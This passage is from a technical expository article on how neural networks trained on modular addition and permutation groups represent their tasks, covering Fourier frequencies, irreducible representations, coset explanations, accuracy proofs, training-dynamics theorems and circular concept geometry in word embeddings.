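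They then worked out what the trained network does. It uses a few frequencies k. For each one, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding, a table of stored vectors for the inputs, places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, through their sines and cosines.
2. The middle layers combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), following identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
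3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every frequency favours the right answer. To see why the network needs more than one, take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with frequencies 1 and 2. The score of c is

cos(2π(8 − c)/7) + cos(4π(8 − c)/7).

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
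|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next best. Adding frequency 2 widens this margin to 1.60, because the highest-scoring wrong answers at frequency 1 (0 and 2) score poorly at frequency 2. Adding frequency 3 would give every wrong answer a total of −0.5 and widen the margin to 3.5.

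Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the remaining 5% was mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

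In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that if the frequencies are random and have equal weight, the number needed for a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula guarantees that six frequencies give a lead of at least 0.6 with at least 90% probability. For a modulus a hundred times as large, nine frequencies give a lead of at least 0.9 with the same probability. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew logarithmically, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn all the frequencies (56 for modulus 113).

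### How the network adds two angles

The second step is the hardest to explain. The identities multiply a function of a by a function of b, but a hidden unit only adds its inputs before applying ReLU. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that networks solve this in two different ways, depending on their attention layer. A "clock" network adds the two angles in its attention layer, which gives a point on the circle at the angle w(a + b). A "pizza" network instead adds the two points as vectors. Their sum lies inside the circle, because

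cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the same holds for the sines.

ReLU units with different phases can turn the half angle into the full one. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed in 2024 that the sum over many such units approximates an integral, which is proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the score from before. The first is a side effect that weakens the signal when a and b are far apart on the circle. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, this factor is 0.62 at frequency 1 and 0.22 at frequency 2. This is another reason to use several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

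The clock and pizza algorithms now look like one algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the hidden units of trained networks, including a "clock" network and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the frequency they plotted in each of these two networks, the inputs formed the same filled disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. The researchers also proved that the clock can't occur if the units' phases meet certain symmetry conditions, which nearly all their trained networks met. This doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, who found the sine and cosine of w(a + b) after the ReLU step, because the disc describes the values before that step.

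Even a simple algorithm can look complicated if we analyse it with the wrong group. Multiplication modulo a prime p is a group operation on the numbers from 1 to p − 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learned it use only a few Fourier frequencies if we list the numbers as powers of a suitable base, although they had seemed to use every frequency. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. The network also turns multiplication into addition, so its frequencies are those of the exponents.

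### Permutations and matrices

The 120 permutations of five objects form a group in which order matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Multiplying single numbers gives the same product in either order, so some of the group's irreps must use matrices larger than 1×1. The group has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The four-dimensional standard irrep describes how a permutation rearranges lists of five numbers that add up to zero.

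Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle any finite group by multiplying such matrices. The embedding stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer computes ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and the output weights give each answer c the score

tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so c = ab gets the top score. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

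The trace in the standard irrep equals the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer one swap away scores 2. If we add the sign irrep with equal weight, the right answer scores 5, answers one swap away score 1, and the best wrong answers, which differ by a cycle of three objects, score 2. Adding the second irrep thus widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answers from 2 to 3, much as adding the second frequency did modulo 7.

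Chughtai and colleagues found both irreps in a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The two traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Of the hidden units, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two never activated. Removing the part of the activations that matched ρ(ab) in the standard irrep raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 for guessing. Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results.

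However, these tests don't show how ReLU units multiply two matrices. In the standard units, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 76.7%.

### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup H is a subset of a group that is itself a group. Multiplying every element of H on the left by a group element g gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects leave object 1 in place, and these form a subgroup. Each of its five left cosets contains the permutations that send object 1 to a particular place, and each of its five right cosets contains those that bring a particular object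 to place 1.

They found that the input to a hidden unit from each permutation was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. This helps, for example, in working out whether a product of two permutations sends object 1 to place 5. The permutation on the right acts first and sends object 1 to some place m. The one on the left then moves the object in some place n to place 5, so the product sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n.

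A hidden unit can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value of n and subtracts the value of m, so the total is zero if m = n. ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, but a second unit with the signs reversed gives a positive output in those cases. If either unit's output is positive, the product doesn't send object 1 to place 5, and the output weights can lower the scores of all permutations that do. Checks for all 25 combinations of object and place together identify the permutation.

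Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to multiply permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every unit whose inputs didn't concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1.

They also explained why the logits had matched the traces. Two permutations share one of these cosets if they send the same object to the same place. The number of objects that ab and c send to the same place equals the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is one more than the trace in the standard irrep. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices, so the logits are consistent with both explanations.

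### Interventions that could not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by altering the trained networks and measuring accuracy. The two inputs to a unit have to cancel, so they expected that reversing the sign of one would ruin accuracy and that reversing both would do little harm, and the results matched. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, got the same pattern for addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so the network has no useful cosets.

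| Accuracy after the change | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Left and right embeddings exchanged | 1% | 3.85% |
| Both signs reversed | 100% | 99.69% |
| Left sign reversed | 0% | 0% |
| ReLU replaced by the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both groups, which Stander and colleagues had counted as evidence against matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel when the network sums its units. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss by making a network that is already correct more confident.

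McCracken and colleagues loosened the definition of a coset to cover prime moduli. Modulo 6, a unit that computes the cosine at frequency 2 is positive only on 0 and 3, which form a coset. Modulo 7, the same cosine is positive on 0, 3 and 4. They call this set an approximate coset, because its members are neighbours on the circle at that frequency. In their account, networks find the answer by combining several approximate cosets, much as we can identify a number modulo 6 from its remainders after division by 2 and 3. This gives modular addition and permutations a common description. But any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points, so finding approximate cosets isn't independent evidence for coset circuits.

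### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues found that the earlier explanations each described part of the same structure. Each hidden unit uses one irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and is nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. A unit has both properties because its weights come from a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. For the standard irrep of the permutations of five objects, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In networks trained on permutations of four objects, Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights.

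Let B be such a set and a a fixed vector. The network has a hidden unit for each pair of vectors b and b′ in B. For inputs x and y, together these units give the answer z the score

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

The matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange the vectors in B. We can therefore relabel the vectors without changing the sum, which gives

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

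The score now depends on a single group element, x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z = xy. The hidden units do not need to multiply ρ(x) by ρ(y).

We can check this by hand for permutations of three objects. Here B consists of three unit vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so any two have an inner product of −½. Choose a so that its inner products with b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU factor is then 1 for the pair (b₁, b₂), 2 for (b₁, b₃), 1 for (b₂, b₃) and 0 for the rest. For the right answer, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and the score is ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. If the answer is wrong by a swap of the first two objects, the first pair becomes b₁ with itself, which has an inner product of 1, and the score falls to −1 + 1 + ½ = ½. No other wrong answer scores higher than this. Wu and colleagues proved that the right answer also scores highest for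 certain irreps of larger groups, including the standard one.

The formula makes the network equivariant in each input. Multiplying x on the left by g moves the score of every answer z to gz, and multiplying y on the right has a similar effect. The architecture doesn't require this, and the trained networks satisfy it only approximately.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To measure how much of a network their explanation accounts for, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The obvious way to find the accuracy is to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations. A good explanation should allow a shorter route:

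1. Build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, using the vectors found in the real one.
2. Compute the lead of the right answer in the idealised network. By equivariance, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which this limit is smaller than the lead. On these pairs, the real network must be right.

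The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. But a poor explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the program can guarantee little or nothing.

The researchers applied the program to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The program's time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time for trying every pair grows with the cube, so the advantage should be larger for larger groups. These times exclude the search for the vectors, which they ran several times for each network.

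The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The mean lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%, although the mean accuracy was 100%. Most bounds were close to either 100% or zero. A similar program based on cosets gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

The researchers used the failures to find what their explanation had missed. In some networks, the vector a differed from one hidden unit to another. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably found a worse solution. Other networks lacked units for some of the pairs. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, as the units in modular addition approximate an integral. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the mean bound was 91.7%, so the other 45 contributed almost nothing to the overall mean. For permutations of four objects, 48% of networks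 had one of these problems, and for the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% did.

All 100 networks used one irrep per unit and were nearly constant on cosets, including those for which the program guaranteed nothing. The two earlier observations are therefore correct but don't explain why the networks get the right answers. The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because the account leaves many of the weights unspecified. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about those weights, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

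### Do networks choose the same irreps?

A network doesn't need every irrep to solve the task, and different runs use different ones. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, differing only in their random seeds, on permutations of five objects. The networks varied in which irreps they learned and how many. The sign and standard irreps were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but that analysing one network doesn't reveal which solution another has learned.

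They had expected networks to prefer irreps with fewer dimensions, but networks learned the standard irrep much more often than another four-dimensional irrep. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the smallest set of vectors that each irrep permutes. The standard irrep needs five vectors and therefore 25 hidden units, one for each pair of vectors. The other four-dimensional irrep needs ten vectors and 100 units. The six-dimensional irrep would need 20 vectors and 400 units, more than three times as many as these networks have.

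Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by this size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. The match is loose in the middle of the ranking, where Chughtai and colleagues describe three irreps as about equally common although their smallest sets have 6, 10 and 12 vectors. Set size also can't predict which irreps an individual run will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which irreps a network uses only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training a simplified network drives each hidden unit to a single irrep.

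### Longer products and operations without inverses

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the task from two elements to a sequence of k. A network with one hidden layer must combine all the elements at once, and the number of hidden units it needs grows roughly as 2^k. The researchers constructed deeper networks that avoid this by multiplying in stages. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time, needs k steps. A network with several layers can multiply neighbouring elements in pairs, so a sequence of eight takes three rounds.

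Other work drops the requirement that every element has an inverse. Multiplication modulo 6 is not a group operation on all six numbers, because 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2, so we can't undo multiplication by 2. The score tr ρ(abc⁻¹) is therefore undefined when c has no inverse. But 2 and 4 form a small group in which 4 is the identity (2 × 4 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4). When the product ab is 2 or 4, a network can score these two answers using their inverses within that group.

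Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, found evidence of this approach in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165. The numbers from 0 to 164 divide into eight such groups, according to the factors they share with 165. Within each of the larger groups, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the embeddings. The attention layer appeared to send each product to the part of the hidden space for its group, where the output weights scored the answers. Most of the detailed results come from a single training run, so they don't show how consistently networks learn this solution.

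*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) turns to an infinite group. No network can store a vector for every element of the group, so the transformer has to work with sequences of basic moves and learn to write each element in a standard form.

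## Can it be proved that training finds irreducible representations?

Networks trained on group operations use irreps even though their architecture doesn't require it and they could solve the task in other ways. For example, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe a network that adds correctly modulo p although its weights aren't concentrated on a few frequencies. An explanation therefore has to involve training. In June 2026, He and colleagues published a proof that tracks the weights during training by rewriting them with a Fourier transform for groups.

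### The Fourier transform on a finite group

A hidden unit in these networks has one incoming weight for each group element, so its weights define a function ν(g) on the group. The Fourier transform converts this function into one matrix for each irrep ρ:

ν̂[ρ] = (1/|G|) Σ_g ν(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

where |G| is the number of group elements. An irrep of dimension d_ρ gives a d_ρ-by-d_ρ matrix. The inverse formula recovers the function:

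ν(g) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(ν̂[ρ] ρ(g)).

The formula loses no information, because the squares of the dimensions add up to |G|. For addition modulo p, every matrix is a single number and the formula is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform.

The six permutations of three objects have two irreps of dimension 1 (the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign) and one of dimension 2. The squares of these dimensions sum to the number of permutations, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For the function that is 1 at the identity permutation and 0 elsewhere, each coefficient is the identity matrix divided by 6. At the identity permutation, the inverse formula gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 2 × 2/6 = 1. A swap has sign −1 and trace 0 in the two-dimensional irrep, so the formula gives 1/6 − 1/6 + 0 = 0. A cycle of all three objects has sign 1 and trace −1, so it gives 1/6 + 1/6 − 2/6 = 0.

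The weights are real numbers, so the coefficient for ρ determines the coefficient for the conjugate irrep, whose matrices have complex-conjugate entries. A unit that uses a complex irrep must therefore use its conjugate too.

### What the theorem states

The network has one hidden layer and squares its activations instead of applying ReLU. Each unit has three lists of weights: θ¹ for the first input, θ² for the second, and ξ for the output. For inputs g₁ and g₂, up to a constant, it adds

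a ξ(g) (θ¹(g₁) + θ²(g₂))²

to the score of each answer g. Training uses the whole multiplication table and has two stages. In the first, the scale a stays fixed at a small value, and the three lists start in random directions and follow gradient flow while keeping length 1. In the second, the lists are frozen and only a changes.

He and colleagues proved that, with probability one, each unit approaches a state with three properties in the first stage:

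1. All coefficients vanish except those for one nontrivial irrep and its conjugate.
2. The three remaining matrices θ̂¹, θ̂² and ξ̂ have rank one, meaning that each is a column vector times a row vector.
3. ξ̂ is a positive multiple of θ̂²θ̂¹, and similar relations give each input matrix from the other two.

For addition modulo p, the third property means that the phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves. The second property has an effect only in irreps with more than one dimension. For example, in a three-dimensional irrep it leaves five free numbers in a matrix with nine entries.

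The formula that Wu and colleagues found in trained ReLU networks has the same structure. Up to positive factors, the three coefficient matrices of its units are abᵀ, −b′aᵀ and −b′bᵀ, where a is the formula's fixed vector and b and b′ come from the set of vectors that the group permutes. All three matrices have rank one, and the third is a positive multiple of the second times the first.

### How the proof works

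The proof first simplifies the loss for scores close to zero, where softmax gives every answer nearly the same probability. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the average difference between the right answer's score and the mean score. Each unit contributes separately to this difference, so the units evolve independently.

In Fourier coordinates, a unit's contribution is proportional to what He and colleagues call its energy,

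Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(ξ̂[ρ]* θ̂²[ρ] θ̂¹[ρ]),

where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps and * means transposing a matrix and conjugating its entries. Gradient flow increases this energy as fast as the length constraints allow. Up to a constant factor, the coefficient for the first input changes at the rate

θ̂²[ρ]* ξ̂[ρ] − |G| Ω θ̂¹[ρ].

The first term involves only one irrep. The second keeps the length at 1 and is the only term through which different irreps affect one another.

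A small example shows why one irrep wins. Suppose a unit contains two frequencies with aligned phases, and all three lists have the same Fourier sizes, r for one frequency and s for the other. With suitable scaling, r² + s² = 1 and the energy is r³ + s³. This is 1 for a single frequency, 0.73 for sizes 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.71 for an equal split. In suitable units of time,

d/dt log(r/s) = r − s,

so the larger frequency keeps gaining on the smaller one. The singular values of aligned matrices within one irrep compete in the same way, which explains why the rank falls to one.

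The next step is to find every state in which the flow can stop. He and colleagues divide them into five classes:

| Energy | What remains in the unit | Can a random start lead there? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | any combination | no, only exceptional starts |
| Zero | the trivial irrep alone | no, only exceptional starts |
| Zero | at least one nontrivial irrep | no, unstable |
| Positive | several irreps, or rank above one | no, unstable |
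| Positive | one irrep and its conjugate, rank one | yes |

For the first class, the proof compares the squared sizes of the three coefficients of each irrep. Gradient flow without the length constraint would conserve the differences between them. With the constraint, the flow multiplies all the differences by a common factor, which grows while the energy is negative. If the flow ended at negative energy, any nonzero difference would grow without limit, which is impossible for lists of length 1. The flow can therefore end there only if all the differences start at zero, which has probability zero for a random start. Only these starts can reach the second class as well.

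The unstable states are saddle points, from which the energy rises in at least one direction. The equal split r = s is an example, since the flow reaches it only from starting points with exactly equal sizes. In general, countably many surfaces, each with fewer dimensions than the full space, cover all the starting points that lead to a saddle, so these points have zero volume.

We can't tell from a probability-one result how long training takes. A unit that starts near an equal split can stay there for a long time. The simplified loss also stays close to the true loss only for a limited time, which grows as *a* shrinks. For any particular start we can choose a small enough *a*, but the theorem doesn't give one value that works for all starts.

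### How the units produce the right answer

The theorem describes individual units, but their contributions must also add up to the right answer. He and colleagues proved that they do for commutative groups in which only the trivial irrep is its own conjugate, such as addition modulo an odd number. This proof assumes that both inputs share the same weights. Because the starting weights are uniformly random, each unit is equally likely to keep any nontrivial frequency, and its phase φ is uniform on the circle.

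For addition of x and y modulo p, let w = 2πk/p. A unit with frequency k and phase φ gives the answer z a score proportional to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) [cos(w(x + y − z)) + 2cos(wz + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + z) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on φ and cancel when we average over many units. Three units of equal strength with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel them exactly. What remains is

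½ cos(w(x + y − z)) + ¼ cos(w(2x − z)) + ¼ cos(w(2y − z)).

Summing over all frequencies turns each cosine into a peak at a single answer. The right answer x + y gets the highest peak, and 2x and 2y get peaks half as high. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 1.25, 6 and 3 score 0.375 each, and all others score −0.5. In the second stage, the scale a grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time, which increases these differences and brings the loss towards zero.

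The vote needs a variety of both frequencies and phases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, built networks by hand with 128 units of equal strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all of them. Using every frequency but restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82.

For noncommutative groups, nobody has proved that the right answer gets the highest score. He and colleagues assume this in their analysis of the second stage and support it with an experiment on a group of 21 elements, which has three one-dimensional irreps and two three-dimensional ones. The network reached perfect accuracy, and each of the 20 units they show kept one irrep and its conjugate. The second singular value of the remaining matrices shrank towards zero relative to the first, and the matrices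 aligned as predicted. The experiment used the theorem's activation function and two-stage training, so it tests the approximations in the proof but not whether ordinary training behaves the same way.

### Comparing the assumptions with ordinary training

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) has a more typical set-up, a network with 256 hidden units that learns addition modulo 97.

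| | Theorem | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | the whole table | 30% of the table |
| Activation | square | ReLU |
| Training method | gradient flow with lists of length 1 | AdamW with weight decay |
| Output scale | small and fixed at first | no separate scale |

Replacing the square with ReLU changes the result only slightly. He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU units with AdamW on the full addition table modulo 23. Each unit concentrated on one frequency, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases aligned as in the theorem. The trained network still answered every pair correctly after they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. With the identity or the cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is no better than guessing. The network therefore depends on the even part of ReLU, which the square resembles.

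ReLU units don't end up with only one frequency, though. When He and colleagues started each unit with a single frequency k, small amounts of 3k and 5k appeared in the input weights, and of 2k and 3k in the output weights. They proved that, for large p, the push towards a multiple rk is weaker by a factor of about r². Morwani and colleagues found that, on addition modulo 71, a typical ReLU unit had about 90% of its Fourier power in one frequency, compared with almost 100% for units that square their input.

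Squaring can also make ordinary training unstable, because a few units with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The theorem avoids this by fixing the lengths of the weight lists.

The gap between theory and practice is bigger for held-out pairs. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 75% of the table and strong weight decay. The network first learned all the training pairs and about 70% of the held-out ones. These were only the pairs (x, y) whose mirror image (y, x) was in the training set, which were easy because both inputs shared the same weights. By then each unit already had a dominant frequency, but the others remained. Weight decay gradually removed them, and the network began to answer the remaining pairs. The competition between frequencies resembles the one in the theorem, but removing the weaker frequencies depends on weight decay,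 which the theorem doesn't include.

He and colleagues list held-out pairs as an open problem for their theory. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) includes a theorem on random splits of the modular addition table, in which Fourier features grow while the loss is low.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a different objection, that earlier theory presupposes the Fourier basis it should explain. It instead uses statistics of the training data, including examples with corrupted labels, to derive which frequencies are selected. The objection has limited force against the 2026 theorem, because any weights can be written in Fourier coordinates and the proof doesn't assume that most coefficients are zero. But the proof relies on the group symmetry of the full table to separate the irreps so neatly. A partial or corrupted table lacks this symmetry, so it needs a different argument.

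### Solutions with the largest margin

Earlier proofs reached similar conclusions without following training from start to finish. Morwani and colleagues studied which networks have the largest margin when the total size of the weights is fixed. The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, measured on the pair of inputs where that gap is smallest. For addition modulo a prime p, with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, they proved that every network with the largest margin has one frequency per hidden unit and uses all the frequencies.

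The proof is closely related to the one above. A unit's lead, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, is proportional to the sum over frequencies of the product of its three Fourier coefficients. This sum is the energy that gradient flow increases in the 2026 theorem. The margin result identifies the best networks, while the later theorem shows where training takes each unit.

To apply the margin result to training, we have to assume that training finds a global minimum of the loss with a very small penalty on the weights. The penalty is also unusual because it sums the cubes of the units' weight norms, while ordinary weight decay uses squares. Doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies its output by eight, and with cubes its penalty grows by the same factor.

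A second theorem covers some groups whose irreps are all real, including the groups of permutations of up to five objects. It again shows that each hidden unit uses one irrep and that every nontrivial irrep appears in the network. For the group of permutations of five objects, the theorem requires at least 1,190 hidden units, far more than the 128 that Chughtai and colleagues used. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network on this group with squared activations and the cubic penalty, its margin approached the predicted value and each unit ended up with a single irrep.

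### Invariance that forces Fourier weights

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about invariant functions that doesn't involve training. For example, suppose a unit with complex weights reads five pixels in a ring and outputs |Σ w_j x_j|². Two sets of weights give the same function only if they differ by a phase, a complex number of size 1. If the function is invariant to shifts, moving the weights one place round the ring must therefore multiply them all by some phase c. Five shifts return every weight to its original place, so c⁵ = 1 and w_j = w₀c^j, which is a single Fourier frequency.

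The theorem extends this argument to any finite group, with unitary matrices in place of phases. It requires that two weight settings of the same size compute the same function only if each unit's weights differ by a unitary matrix. This excludes many ordinary networks, because swapping their hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. For example, a convolution followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions is invariant to shifts for any filter.

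The researchers also proved that we can recover an unknown group's whole multiplication table from the weights of a suitable network if the network is nearly invariant and its weights are nearly orthonormal. They demonstrated this with a trained model.

### Learning one irrep at a time

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues analysed the order in which a network learns irreps. They start from weights close to zero, so most units have almost no effect. The weights of these units slowly turn towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most, then some of them grow quickly and the loss drops. The process repeats for the next irrep, so the loss falls in steps.

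The network reads and predicts encodings of group elements, which are reordered copies of one fixed list x. For a sequence of k elements, the next irrep learned is the one with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C_ρ d_ρ)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest singular value of the encoding's coefficient, and C_ρ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for a complex one. If all the coefficients have equal strength, a real two-dimensional irrep scores 0.71 times as much as a real one-dimensional irrep for k = 2, but only 0.25 times as much for k = 5. Networks trained on the symmetries of a triangle did learn the sign irrep first, and the delay before the two-dimensional one grew with k. The starting weights were also larger for longer sequences, however, so the delays aren't strictly comparable.

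He and colleagues found an apparently opposite preference in their networks for permutations of four objects, where more units settled on higher-dimensional irreps. In both theories, lower-dimensional irreps can reach a higher energy when k = 2. But a random start gives more weight to higher-dimensional irreps, and in He and colleagues' first stage each unit settles on an irrep independently of the others. The number of units that use each irrep can therefore follow a different pattern from the order in which a network learns the irreps.

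The stepwise analysis assumes a polynomial activation of degree k, squared error and training on the full table. It also assumes that units stay with their irrep while they grow, which held more closely in experiments with smaller starting weights. ReLU networks learned irreps in a similar order, but networks appeared to learn several irreps at once with tanh for k = 2 and GELU for k = 3. The theory relies on the degree-k term in the activation's expansion around zero, and tanh has no squared term and GELU no cubic term.

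## Do regularities of text give language models symmetric geometry?

Language models also place some concepts on circles, even though they aren't trained on group multiplication tables. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles in their hidden representations. Other researchers found that historical years lie along an open curve with ripples. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a linear map can recover a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations.

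*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all three patterns to how often words appear near each other in text. Its proofs cover word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and store one fixed vector for each word.

### From word counts to a circle

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. Karkada and colleagues work with the matrix

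M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry of M is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. In an earlier paper, Karkada and others showed that training a word embedding roughly amounts to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce M. Multiplying an eigenvector of M by M only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The best d-dimensional embedding uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The word vectors are determined only up to a rotation, so the theory predicts their coordinates along the principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

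Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February co-occur as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. This symmetry makes the month part of M circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted cyclically by one place.

The four seasons give a smaller example. Suppose the first row of the matrix is (0.6, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1), for winter, spring, summer and autumn. Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by this matrix gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. Using the two lists as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in order. After scaling, the circle's radius is 0.63. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1),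 has eigenvalue 0.2 and moves winter and summer up by 0.22 and spring and autumn down by the same amount. The constant list is also an eigenvector, but subtracting the average vector removes it.

The same thing happens for any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle. Multiplying by a circulant matrix is a convolution, and shifting a wave gives a wave of the same frequency, so the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. They come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and using a pair as coordinates places the points on a circle.

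The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. For months, Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential decline. They let a coordinate x run from −1 to 1 over the year and use

C(Δx) = Σ_n e^(−|Δx + 2n|/σ),

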